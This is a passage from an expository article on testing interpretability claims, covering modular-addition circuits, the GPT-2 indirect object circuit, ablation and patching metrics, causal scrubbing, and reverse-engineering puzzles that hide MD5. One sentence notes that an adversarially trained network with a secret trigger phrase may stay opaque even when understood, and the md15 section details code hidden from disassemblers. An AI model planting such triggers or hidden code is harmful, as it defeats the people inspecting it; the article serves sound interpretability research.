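In one respect these programs are better evidence than a reconstruction from outputs alone, because Huang and colleagues obtained them by simplifying the network's own calculation. This matters because several mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They extracted two different programs from transformers trained to copy strings in which no pair of adjacent tokens repeats. One looks up combinations of three tokens in a separate step at each position, while the other uses only selection and combination. Nobody could have distinguished the two programs by comparing the copied strings.

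### Same answers, different algorithms

This limitation usually does no harm in binary analysis. *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026) notes that decompiled code can match the results of all its tests without reproducing the internal structure of the original. An analyst who replaces the disguised addition with x + y is changing the structure on purpose. The binary computes an XOR and an AND, but the analyst wants to know what the whole expression computes. But an interpretability researcher who names the algorithm inside a network is making a claim about the network's structure.

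The best-known example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, that number is 12, so a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59. The networks typically learned to place the numbers around a circle, representing each number a by the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is 2πk/59 and the whole number k determines how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Zhong and colleagues described two ways to compute the answer from two such points.

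The clock algorithm adds the angles. It relies on identities such as

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

and so has to multiply coordinates of one point by coordinates of the other. Each possible answer c then gets the logit cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. On an ordinary clock face, 10 lies at 300° and 3 at 90°. Their midpoint is about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, at 15°. Doubling this angle gives 30°, which is one o'clock. Pairs with the same sum all have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which pair of opposite slices the midpoint lies in. This takes an absolute value, which is easier for such a network than multiplication. The resulting logit is

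|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It is the same for every c, so it doesn't change which answer scores highest unless it is zero, which happens when the two points are exactly opposite. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. With 59 numbers, no two points are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network compensates by using several circles with different spacings. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when the researchers left it only one circle, and 91.4% when they left it three.

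There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible inputs, so anyone can try them all. If a clock network and a pizza network both answer everything correctly, they are equivalent on every input to each other and to the one-line program `(a + b) % 59`, which uses no circles. Even a complete check of the answers therefore doesn't show which mechanism a network uses.

Zhong and colleagues therefore looked beyond the answers and compared a network with ordinary attention to one whose attention was fixed, so that it could not use attention to multiply. When they isolated one circle at a time in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in its logits. The clock formula still explained about 75%, so a formula for the wrong algorithm can fit fairly well.

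They also checked whether a small change to the first number's representation affects a logit in the same way as the same change to the second. The effects should match in the pizza algorithm, which uses only the average of the two representations, but generally not in the clock algorithm. On this measure of symmetry, where 100% means identical effects, the fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%. They then measured how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs of numbers with the same distance between them, relative to its overall variation. A low value suggests the pizza algorithm, because the logit in that algorithm depends on the distance between the numbers. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They concluded that the fixed-attention network used the pizza algorithm and the ordinary one used the clock algorithm.

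Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded the same two networks and examined groups of neurons in the layer after attention. If the ordinary network added angles, pairs with the same sum should by then be at the same point on a circle. Instead, the inputs to these neurons formed a filled disc in both networks, as they would if each network had added the two points. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed the same pattern, with hardly any difference between the two kinds of attention. They write that the clock circuit is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

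*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a description that fits both. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, which are about four apart for one group in the pizza network. Together, the groups single out one number. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others.

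The newer evidence makes it hard to maintain that the ordinary network is a pure clock, but the measurements by Zhong and colleagues still show that the two networks' logits respond differently to the distance between the inputs. Whether the networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description should be. They share the general method and the shape of their early representations, but differ in some details of how they turn these into logits. Both sides had to argue from logits, gradients and activations because the networks' answers are consistent with either account.

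## Removing and replacing parts of the network

An analyst who suspects that a function checks a program's serial number can edit the program to skip that function, enter a wrong number and see whether the pop-up window still appears. Interpretability researchers similarly remove parts of a network (ablation) or replace its activations (patching) and measure how the output changes. These experiments can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answers if the mechanisms respond differently to such changes. But the results are easy to misread, because a network can compensate for a missing part and because there are many ways to remove one.

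### The indirect object circuit

The best-known example is the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with the indirect object, Mary. They generated sentences like this from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the difference averaged 3.56.

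The explanation is a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the example the names are Mary, John and John, which leaves Mary. Duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and record the position of the first. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it keeps later heads from attending to John. Name mover heads then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. Some induction heads also help detect the repetition. Two "negative" name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, perhaps to reduce the model's loss when it is wrong.

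The circuit contains 26 heads, each included only at the positions in the sentence where it performs its function. This amounts to 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. Their method, path patching, replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network. To find the name movers, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the contribution it makes on a sentence with three unrelated names. For three heads, this greatly reduced the logit difference. They then checked that these heads copy names. Given a name to attend to, each of the three ranked that name among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Next, they used patching to find heads that influence the name movers, and they repeated this process back to the start of the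 sentence.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Running the circuit alone meant switching off every other head. Setting activations to zero gave noisy results, probably because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the network may rely on a head's usual average. The experiments therefore used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. These followed the same templates as the original sentences but had three different names, such as Mary, John and Anna, so the average still indicates that a name should come next, but not which one. Averaging over the original sentences would have removed too little information, because one name occurs twice in each of them and the average would still have indicated a repetition.

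Let M be the full network, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference that a set of heads produces when the researchers ablate all the others. A backslash means "without", so M∖K is the network without the heads in K. Faithfulness requires

|F(M) − F(C)|

to be small. Circuit completeness requires

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

to be small for every subset K of the circuit, so the circuit and the network must react alike to the same damage. Minimality requires that for every part v of the circuit there is some set K of other parts for which

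|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

is large. In other words, there must be some situation in which v makes a difference.

The tests use the sets K because a network can contain redundant parts. Suppose a network contains two identical chains of parts, A and B, and either chain alone produces a logit difference of 4. A circuit that consists only of A is perfectly faithful, since it also scores 4. But if we remove A from both the circuit and the network, the circuit is empty and scores 0, while the network still scores 4 through B, so the completeness test shows that the circuit is missing a chain. If the circuit contains both chains, removing one part of A does not change the score as long as B works, so the part looks unnecessary. If we remove B first, removing the same part lowers the score from 4 to 0, which shows that it belongs in the circuit.

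GPT-2 small has such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads started to copy the name. A small effect after removal therefore doesn't prove that a part was unused. Wang and colleagues called the eight most influential of these other heads "backup name movers". In the intact network, four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect that the redundancy comes from dropout, a training method that disables random parts of a network.

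### What the circuit passed and failed

The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the network's 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the performance. It also passed the minimality test, although the threshold was low. Every part changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, and a few changed it by only slightly more.

Completeness was harder to establish. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues used three methods to look for subsets whose removal made the circuit and the network behave differently. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers, produced little difference between the two. A greedy search, which built subsets one part at a time to make the difference as large as possible, found some for which it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.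 These subsets mixed heads from several classes and usually had no obvious interpretation. The circuit therefore fails the completeness criterion, which covers every subset.

They also scored a naive circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers and some other heads. It came within 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it would have been preferred on faithfulness alone. Removing random subsets and whole classes of heads quickly showed that it was incomplete, because the network kept working after removals that broke the circuit. But on the worst subsets found by greedy search, the two circuits did about equally badly. The completeness test can therefore rank circuits differently depending on how hard someone searches for bad subsets.

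All these scores also depend on the MLPs running. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads and never ablated MLPs when they tested the circuit. Removing any single MLP other than the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. The 1.1% figure therefore covers only the attention heads involved. Most of the calculation that turns their output into an answer is outside that figure or unexplained.

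### Completeness scores that mean different things

Later papers often report a simpler completeness score. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define it as

(m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. This is the share of the behaviour that survives when the circuit is gone. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. If the network favours the right answer by 4, the fully ablated network by 0 and the network without the circuit by 0.4, the completeness score is 0.1, which is good.

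Apart from the scaling, this is Wang and colleagues' test for a single subset, where K is the whole circuit. It can miss omissions that testing other subsets would reveal. Suppose a network needs an inhibition head and also either a name mover or its backup. A circuit made of the inhibition head and the name mover is faithful. Removing both heads breaks the network, because the backup can't work without the inhibition head, so the completeness score is a perfect 0 even though the circuit lacks the backup. Removing only the name mover from both the circuit and the network would reveal the omission, since the circuit would fail and the network would not.

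In *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026), completeness is again best at 0, but the score compares probabilities and has no fully ablated baseline. The model has five layers, allows only eight neurons per MLP layer to be active at once, and was trained on simple children's stories. It gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after a sentence about hungry Jack looking for something. Eleven neurons reproduce 95% of that probability. Their completeness score is 0.2, which means that "eat" keeps a fifth of its original probability after those neurons are removed, though a reader who assumes that 1 is perfect would think 0.2 a poor result.

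Faithfulness has no standard scale either. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The score is 1 − KL/KL_cut, where KL_cut is the divergence after cutting every connection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the KL divergence itself as faithfulness, so the best score there is 0.

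| Source | Faithfulness | Best score | Test of what happens without the circuit | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gap in logit difference | 0 | "Completeness": gap between circuit and network after removing the same parts from both | 0 |
| Arora and colleagues | Share of logit difference retained | 1 | "Completeness": share that survives removal | 0 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Share of probability retained | 1 | "Completeness": share that survives removal | 0 |
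| Khadka | 1 − KL/KL_cut | 1 | "Necessity": share of the behaviour that survives removal | 0 |
| *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | KL divergence | 0 | "Necessity": accuracy after removal | 0 |

The definition of minimality varies too. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* it is the share of the network's edges that the circuit contains, which does not show whether each edge is necessary. The size of a circuit also depends on the unit. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B for nearly perfect scores on choosing between singular and plural verbs when they counted activations inside the MLPs. When they counted the MLPs' outputs instead, circuits had to be about 100 times larger.

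### A circuit with 189 heads

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a more recent and much larger circuit, which a model uses to learn a labelling task from examples in its prompt. The prompt might label a complaint about cold soup "bar" and a description of a lovely evening "foo", continue with more examples like these, and end with a new, unlabelled complaint. The model could not have learned in training that "bar" means a complaint, so it has to work this out from the examples.

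According to Gao and Gao, the model uses the prompt as a small memory. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence, such as complaint or praise, into the label that follows it. About 90 "reader" heads in later layers compare the class of the new sentence with these stored classes and copy the labels that match. About two dozen "brake" heads make the most recent label less likely, which offsets the readers' bias towards recent examples.

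They measured performance by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. A margin of 2 nats means the model assigns the correct label about seven times the probability of the wrong one. To test faithfulness, they kept the heads they had named and replaced the output of all the others, but only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. Earlier positions ran as usual. The test therefore shows whether the named heads can read the memory, but not whether the account of how the model writes it is complete, for which they relied on patching.

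With 79 heads, the circuit retained about 60% of the margin. This ranged from 49% to 77%, depending on the kind of label and on whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt. Random sets of about the same size did no better than keeping no heads. A later search on prompts whose labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", added 110 heads. The resulting circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. With replacement values from other prompts, the margin rose from 0.55 to 1.44 nats on made-up symbol labels and from 1.14 to 2.40 nats on rare words.

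A score above the original means that the discarded parts, on balance, suppressed the answer, as many of the discarded late heads do here. Korznikov and colleagues give the same explanation for faithfulness scores above 1. A circuit that leaves out such parts is more confident than the network but a less accurate copy of it. The distance from the intact model, |F(M) − F(C)|, is larger for the 189-head circuit than for the 79-head one, at 0.89 against 0.28 nats on symbol labels and 1.26 against 0.47 nats on rare words.

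Gao and Gao regard the larger circuit as complete in the layers where the mechanism operates, since removing the remaining heads there no longer hurts. That is a reasonable test of whether the circuit contains everything needed to find the right label, but too generous a test of whether it accounts for the model's behaviour, which the brakes also affect. When Gao and Gao removed 24 brakes from the intact model, the margin rose by 1.39 nats, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads, but the model became biased toward whichever label came last.

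The circuit also has no small core. Removing any one reader lowered the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing 20 together lowered it by 0.74. Gao and Gao attribute this to the limited strength of each head. None contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 needs at least seven heads. But strength is only part of the reason. Removing 17 of the 20 readers lowered the margin on rare words by 0.89 nats, and quadrupling the output of the other three only reduced that loss to 0.46, so the 17 must carry information that those three lack. Gao and Gao did not run the minimality test of Wang and colleagues, in which a part may count as necessary once others are removed.

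### What patching adds, and a patch that cannot fail

Ablation shows that a part matters, while patching can show what information it carries. Gao and Gao exchanged the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, which reversed the correct answer and changed Qwen's margin by −7.18 nats. They then ran the original prompt, but patched in the keys and values from the exchanged prompt at the label tokens in every layer. A token's key determines how much attention heads pay to it, and its value is what they copy from it. This patch reproduced the change in margin exactly.

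This perfect result gives no information about the mechanism. The two prompts differ only at the label tokens, so if every other position receives from those tokens exactly what it would have received in the exchanged prompt, it must compute the same thing as in that prompt. Gao and Gao prove this layer by layer and note that it holds even for a transformer with random weights. A reviewer had pointed this out to them.

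Patching only the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the change, which suggests that they carry the identity of the label. Gao and Gao then kept the labels the same and replaced one example sentence with one of the other class. This changed the margin by −2.87 nats, and patching the keys in the same layers reproduced −2.35 of that. As a control, they used a different sentence of the same class and length, and no patch from that prompt moved the margin by more than 0.06 nats. These results support their claim that the model stores the class in the key and the label in the value.

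They also tested the connections between parts. On fresh prompts with rare words as labels, replacing one example sentence with one of the other class lowered the margin by 1.80 nats. Patching in only the outputs of 20 readers from the changed prompts lowered it by 1.08 nats, or 60% as much. This effect shrank to 0.81 when they kept the inputs of the attention heads in the last six layers at their original values, and to 0.39 when they also kept the inputs of the MLPs in those layers fixed. Late attention heads therefore pass on about a quarter of what the readers contribute and late MLPs about two fifths, while the rest reaches the output directly. Finding readers and late "copier" heads in the same network would not have shown how much the readers affect the output through those heads.

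### Results that depend on the method of removal

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the indirect object circuit using different methods. Its score, previously 87%, rose above 100% with some methods and fell below 0% with others. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one.

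Replacing activations with those from a single other sentence gave lower scores than replacing them with an average, and ablating at every position in the sentence lowered scores further. Cutting individual connections gave much higher scores than removing whole heads. Cutting connections is the test that best fits the original claim, because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, yet its median score was well over 100%. Even the number of sentences used to compute the averages affected the scores.

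The order of the arithmetic also affected the score. Suppose the logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another in the full network, and 3 and 2 in the circuit. Both pairs average 2.5, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. But the circuit scores 75% on the first prompt and 200% on the second, and averaging those scores gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages. Averaging the per-prompt scores gave substantially higher results for their circuit, and some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well.

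These differences arise partly because the methods test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose mechanism is known exactly because it was compiled by Tracr. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection from the input to an attention head supplies only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. Replacing its activation with one from another string therefore changes nothing, and by that test the connection is not part of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero destroys the information about position, so by that test the connection is essential. An earlier study had judged three automatic circuit-finding methods imperfect on this model. It had used zero ablation to decide on the correct circuit, but the methods searched by replacing activations. When Miller and colleagues used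 replacement for both, all three methods found the correct circuit.

For the indirect object task, a circuit found with zero ablation would include the parts that work out that a name should come next, while one found with mean ablation would include only the parts that choose between names. Both are valid, but a claim about "the circuit" is incomplete without the ablation method. The researcher also has to choose suitable replacement values within a method. When Gao and Gao used averages from ordinary text, their named heads did no better than random ones, because the replacements were too unlike anything the late layers normally receive. Their first attempt at using activations from another prompt made the circuit look too good. They took the activations from the next prompt in the file, which contained the same sentences with different made-up labels and so leaked the pattern the model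 was supposed to find. The 79-head circuit appeared to beat the intact model by 0.49 nats on symbol labels, but with suitable prompts it fell short by 0.28 nats.

Another choice is how much of a component to keep. Suppose a circuit includes one of a head's 100 outgoing connections. Edge-level scoring keeps only that connection, while source-level scoring keeps all 100 because the head is in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two methods in five Pythia language models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a task of copying sequences of unrelated words. The researchers extracted circuits using different groups of words, such as common and rare ones, then tested the connections that all the circuits shared. This shared core's measured accuracy was higher under source-level scoring than under edge-level scoring, by 85 percentage points in the largest model and 22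 in the smallest. These figures are for the shared core, not the complete circuits, but they show that source-level scoring can credit a circuit with the effects of connections outside it.

In Miller and colleagues' results, edge-level scores aren't always lower. They measured the logit difference, which can rise when a test cuts connections that oppose the answer, whereas accuracy can't go above 100%. If a circuit consists of connections, the edge-level test is the right one, whether it raises or lowers the score.

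### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Even with a fixed method, the tests may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

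They searched in the two ways researchers normally do. Starting from the network, they listed all its subnetworks and found many that computed XOR without error. For each of these, they found several valid ways to interpret its neurons as logical operations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for neurons whose activations behaved like its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms, and the network matched both perfectly, each in more than one place. These explanations are incompatible because they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but disagree about the algorithm or its location.

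Automatic methods also return different circuits in real language models, not just in a network with six hidden neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* repeated each extraction three times with fresh samples of the same kind of data. In the largest Pythia model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared all three times, yet each circuit was about as accurate on the other runs' test data as on its own. Khadka's method, which trains one program to find circuits for many tasks, first returned 1,175 connections for a simple logic puzzle. After a little more training on that puzzle, it returned 290, and the smaller circuit was more faithful (0.92 versus 0.83).

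The Pythia results are less troubling than those of Méloux and colleagues. Connections that appeared in at least three of the five data conditions accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest, and they included the familiar heads for copying text. The researchers conclude that the circuits share one mechanism and differ only in interchangeable details. As a check, they ran their tests on small transformers they had trained to follow two different rules, and the tests detected separate mechanisms. Extracting a circuit only once doesn't show which of its connections are interchangeable. The researchers recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

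### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

Ablation can test which parts matter, but an explanation usually also describes what those parts do. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 to test that description too. An explanation implies that certain differences between inputs are irrelevant to a given part. The tester therefore replaces the part's activation with one from another input that differs only in those ways, and does the same throughout the network. A drop in performance would mean the explanation has left something out.

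Wang and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind on one step of their circuit, to test their hypothesis that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position of the repeated name and not the name itself. When they patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position, the effect was less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, which use the information. When they patched in outputs from sentences with the position altered, it was at least 88%. An ordinary ablation would have shown only that these heads matter.

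A full causal scrub takes a lot of computation because it treats every route from input to output separately. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a route can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them, and then pass through the MLP or bypass it. Over 12 layers, that makes about 10¹⁷ routes. Miller and colleagues say the approach is often intractable in practice and left it out of their experiments. It also shares a weakness with other tests that take replacements from similar inputs. The replacement preserves anything a part does identically on all those inputs, so the explanation can omit it without scoring worse.

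Causal abstraction starts with a complete candidate algorithm and compares it with the network step by step. Suppose the claim is that a network adds three numbers by first computing a + b and then adding c. A tester runs it on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activation that supposedly holds a + b with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. The stored sum should now be 9, so the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. This swap is called an interchange intervention, and the share of such predictions that are correct is the interchange intervention accuracy. The test is demanding because the network has to produce a specific answer that is wrong for both inputs, not just perform worse.

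Researchers rarely know in advance which neurons hold an intermediate result, and it may be spread over many of them. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to look for a combination of neurons that holds it. Nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate the accuracy from a random sample of inputs because they can't try every intervention. Certified circuits replace some of this sampling with a mathematical guarantee. Testing a circuit on other kinds of prompts is a separate check.

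High interchange accuracy can also be too easy to get. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the researchers swapped all the activations at the final position in one layer between prompts with common and rare words. In all but the smallest model, the answer followed the swapped activations at least 94% of the time, which they took as evidence that the model represents both kinds of word in the same way. To show that the test could fail, they repeated it in the first three layers, where the answer never followed the swapped activations. But the same swap after the last layer would succeed every time in any network, because the answer depends only on those activations. A swap is more informative when it moves one intermediate result and leaves the rest in place.

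A perfect interchange accuracy doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. Both XOR algorithms in the experiment by Méloux and colleagues had an interchange accuracy of 1 for every intermediate step. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters, since an explanation might only need to predict and control the network. Either algorithm would do for changing a model's answers by intervening on it, if its predictions come true. But someone who claims to have found the algorithm the network actually runs would need more evidence than this test, because both algorithms pass it.

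## Accounting for every part

The tests described so far check parts that an analyst has already identified, on inputs the analyst has chosen. Full accounting is stricter because it requires the analyst to explain every byte of a program, or every weight of a network, or show that it is irrelevant. Hardly anyone attempts this, so it helps to know when the unexplained parts could overturn a claim.

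Two puzzles are useful here because both hide MD5, one in a binary and the other in a neural network. MD5 is a hash function that turns an input of any length into 16 bytes. It is quick to compute, but the only known practical way to recover an unknown input from those bytes is to guess inputs and hash them.

### A padding instruction in md15

Only two teams solved the binary md15, a puzzle in a 2019 capture-the-flag contest, where teams try to extract secret strings from programs. The organisers, hxp, released it with the abstract of a joke paper that announced a practical attack on MD5. The program takes 16 printable characters, XORs them with a row of 16 h's and hashes the result. It does the same with a row of x's and a row of p's, then prints a smiley if the three hashes match three stored values.

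In *MD15 writeup*, oranav recounts that the team pasten worked out this much and then seemed to face an impossible task, reversing MD5. So the team looked for a mistake in the program's MD5 code, which came from a little-used library. The library computes four hashes at once and has a bug in the last two, but the program uses only the first. Standard test inputs gave the right hashes. oranav also compiled a program that compared the library with OpenSSL, a widely used implementation, on a billion random inputs, and every hash agreed. The hashes were also correct when the team ran md15 itself in a debugger.

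Some members of the team began to think the puzzle had no solution. Then the organisers hinted that people should stop reading cryptography papers, and the team resolved to explain every byte of the binary. This led them to `0F 1F 80 E9 F3 92 00`, a seven-byte NOP, which is an instruction that does nothing. Compilers put NOPs between functions as padding, and IDA had labelled this one as alignment. But a compiler's seven-byte NOP normally ends in four zeros. Because instructions on this kind of processor vary in length, the same bytes can mean something different if the processor starts reading partway through. If it starts at the fourth byte and includes the zero that comes next in the file, it reads `E9 F3 92 00 00`, a jump to address A700.

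The disassemblers showed no code at that address because the file records where its code ends, and the tools stop there. But Linux loads memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, so it also loads whatever follows the code on the last page, and the processor can run it. The organisers had put extra code there. They reached it by altering a start-up function to call an address eight bytes too far on, in the middle of the NOP. Rschju notes in *MD5 Preimages from Multiple Outputs with Known Input Differentials*, the full version of the joke paper, that analysts tend to ignore such functions because compilers add them to programs of every kind.

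The hidden code runs before the rest of the program and tests the input. If the input passes, the code rewrites the MD5 function in memory so that only the first 12 of its 64 steps have any effect. Those 12 steps are easy to reverse. Each step mixes in four bytes of the message, so the 16 unknown characters go into the first four steps. Steps 5 to 12 use known padding, which lets a solver undo them and recover the values after step 4. MD5's starting values are public, so the solver knows the values both before and after the first four steps. Together, these determine the four unknown pieces of the message.

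The team was right about the library and all the code its tools displayed, but it wrongly assumed that this was the whole program.

### What a billion trials can miss

The billion trials could never have found the hidden code, because they ran on a program that oranav had compiled separately. But suppose the team had run them on md15 itself. Neither the organisers nor the team say how rare the trigger was. If one random input in 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) set it off, the chance that n random trials would all miss it is

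(1 − 2⁻⁴⁰)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/2⁴⁰)

For a billion trials, n/2⁴⁰ is about 0.0009, so the team would miss the trigger about 99.9% of the time. To have a 95% chance of hitting it, they would need 3.3 trillion trials. The hidden code checks the input only when the program starts, so the team would have to launch the program again for each trial. At a thousand launches a second, 3.3 trillion trials would take about 104 years.

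Testers often report code coverage as well as the number of trials. Coverage is the share of a program's instructions or branches that ran in at least one test, and it shows which code nobody has tried. To calculate that share, an analyst without source code usually takes the total from the disassembler. For md15, that total would leave out the hidden code, so coverage of the listing could reach 100% without indicating that anything was missing. High coverage also doesn't mean that the instructions do what the analyst thinks. If the analyst has mistaken XOR for addition, a test with 1 and 2 runs every instruction and still gives the expected sum, 3.

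Tracing which instructions run would have exposed the hidden code on the first try. That code has to run on every input to check for the trigger, so even an ordinary run takes the processor to an address that isn't in the listing. According to Rschju, anyone who steps through the program one instruction at a time can see the jump. Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows also gave a clue. It enforces the stated end of the code, so md15 crashed there as soon as it started. The organisers knew about this and took the risk. An analyst can notice either clue without knowing the trigger, but has to guess it to find the hidden code by testing outputs.

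### A neural network that computes MD5

Jane Street, a trading firm, published a neural network with all its weights and asked readers to work out what it does. The network takes text of up to 55 characters and outputs 0 for almost everything, including the sample input "vegetable dog". A student named Alex noticed that the weights were all whole numbers, so somebody must have designed the network by hand.

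He began at the end. The last two layers compare 16 computed values with 16 stored bytes. For a computed value v and a stored byte x, they calculate

ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves others alone. If v equals x, this is 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If v is one higher, it is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, and every other whole number also gives 0. The network adds the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the total is positive only if all 16 values match.

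Alex then wanted a solver to work backwards from a match to an input. To make the problem smaller, he merged nodes that only passed a value along, merged neurons with identical inputs, and dropped each ReLU that could never receive a negative number. This reduced the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. None of these changes affects the output on any valid input, so he had accounted for more than 1.9 million nodes without interpreting them. The solver still didn't finish. He worked out the range of values each node could take and switched to a different kind of solver, which got the problem down to 20,000 true-or-false variables after a day and then made no more progress.

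So he guessed that it was a hash function, because a puzzle like this would need a function that is hard to run backwards, and the widths of the layers repeated the same pattern 32 times. He gave the network some strings, computed several common hashes of them with other programs, and compared these with the values in the second-to-last layer. Only MD5 matched. This didn't prove that the network always computes MD5, and Alex found that the hashes were wrong for inputs longer than 32 characters.

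He spent two days tracing the fault. Using an ordinary MD5 program, he recorded each variable's values and searched the network's 32 blocks for neurons with the same values. Some groups of neurons corresponded exactly to a variable, and others held intermediate results. He could then follow a long input through both calculations until they diverged, which happened in the first seven layers, where the network works out the length of the message in bits. MD5 stores the length in several bytes, none of which can hold more than 255. A 48-character message has 384 bits, so the bytes should be 128, 1, 0, 0 (128 + 1 × 256 = 384), but the network stored 384, 0, 0, 0.

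Alex hoped that this bug would let him reverse the hash, but when he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that it was an accident. He had to guess the answer, and hints in the puzzle pointed to two lowercase English words. He had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words. A longer list contained the answer, "bitter lesson". He had known almost exactly how the network worked and still couldn't work out the input from it. Similarly, someone could understand a network that an adversary has trained to respond to a secret phrase and still be unable to find the phrase.

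*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) describes a shorter solution: take the stored hash from the last two of the 2,721 layers and try likely phrases. This can find the phrase without using the other 2,719 layers, provided the solver knows or guesses that they compute MD5.

It isn't enough to support the claim that the network computes MD5 for every input it accepts. Fewer than one in 10⁴⁵ strings of up to 55 printable characters have 32 characters or fewer, so that claim is false for nearly all possible inputs. Someone who typed short phrases could easily miss this, but a handful of random strings of random length would expose it. In md15, by contrast, random inputs were almost useless.

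### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Alex's simplifications and a list of visited addresses are both hard to apply to a trained network. Its weights are rarely whole numbers, and nearly all of them are used in every run, so a single input gives almost complete coverage. Researchers instead estimate how much of a calculation their description includes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) does this for individual prompts.

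They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates a language model's MLPs using millions of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same for about half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

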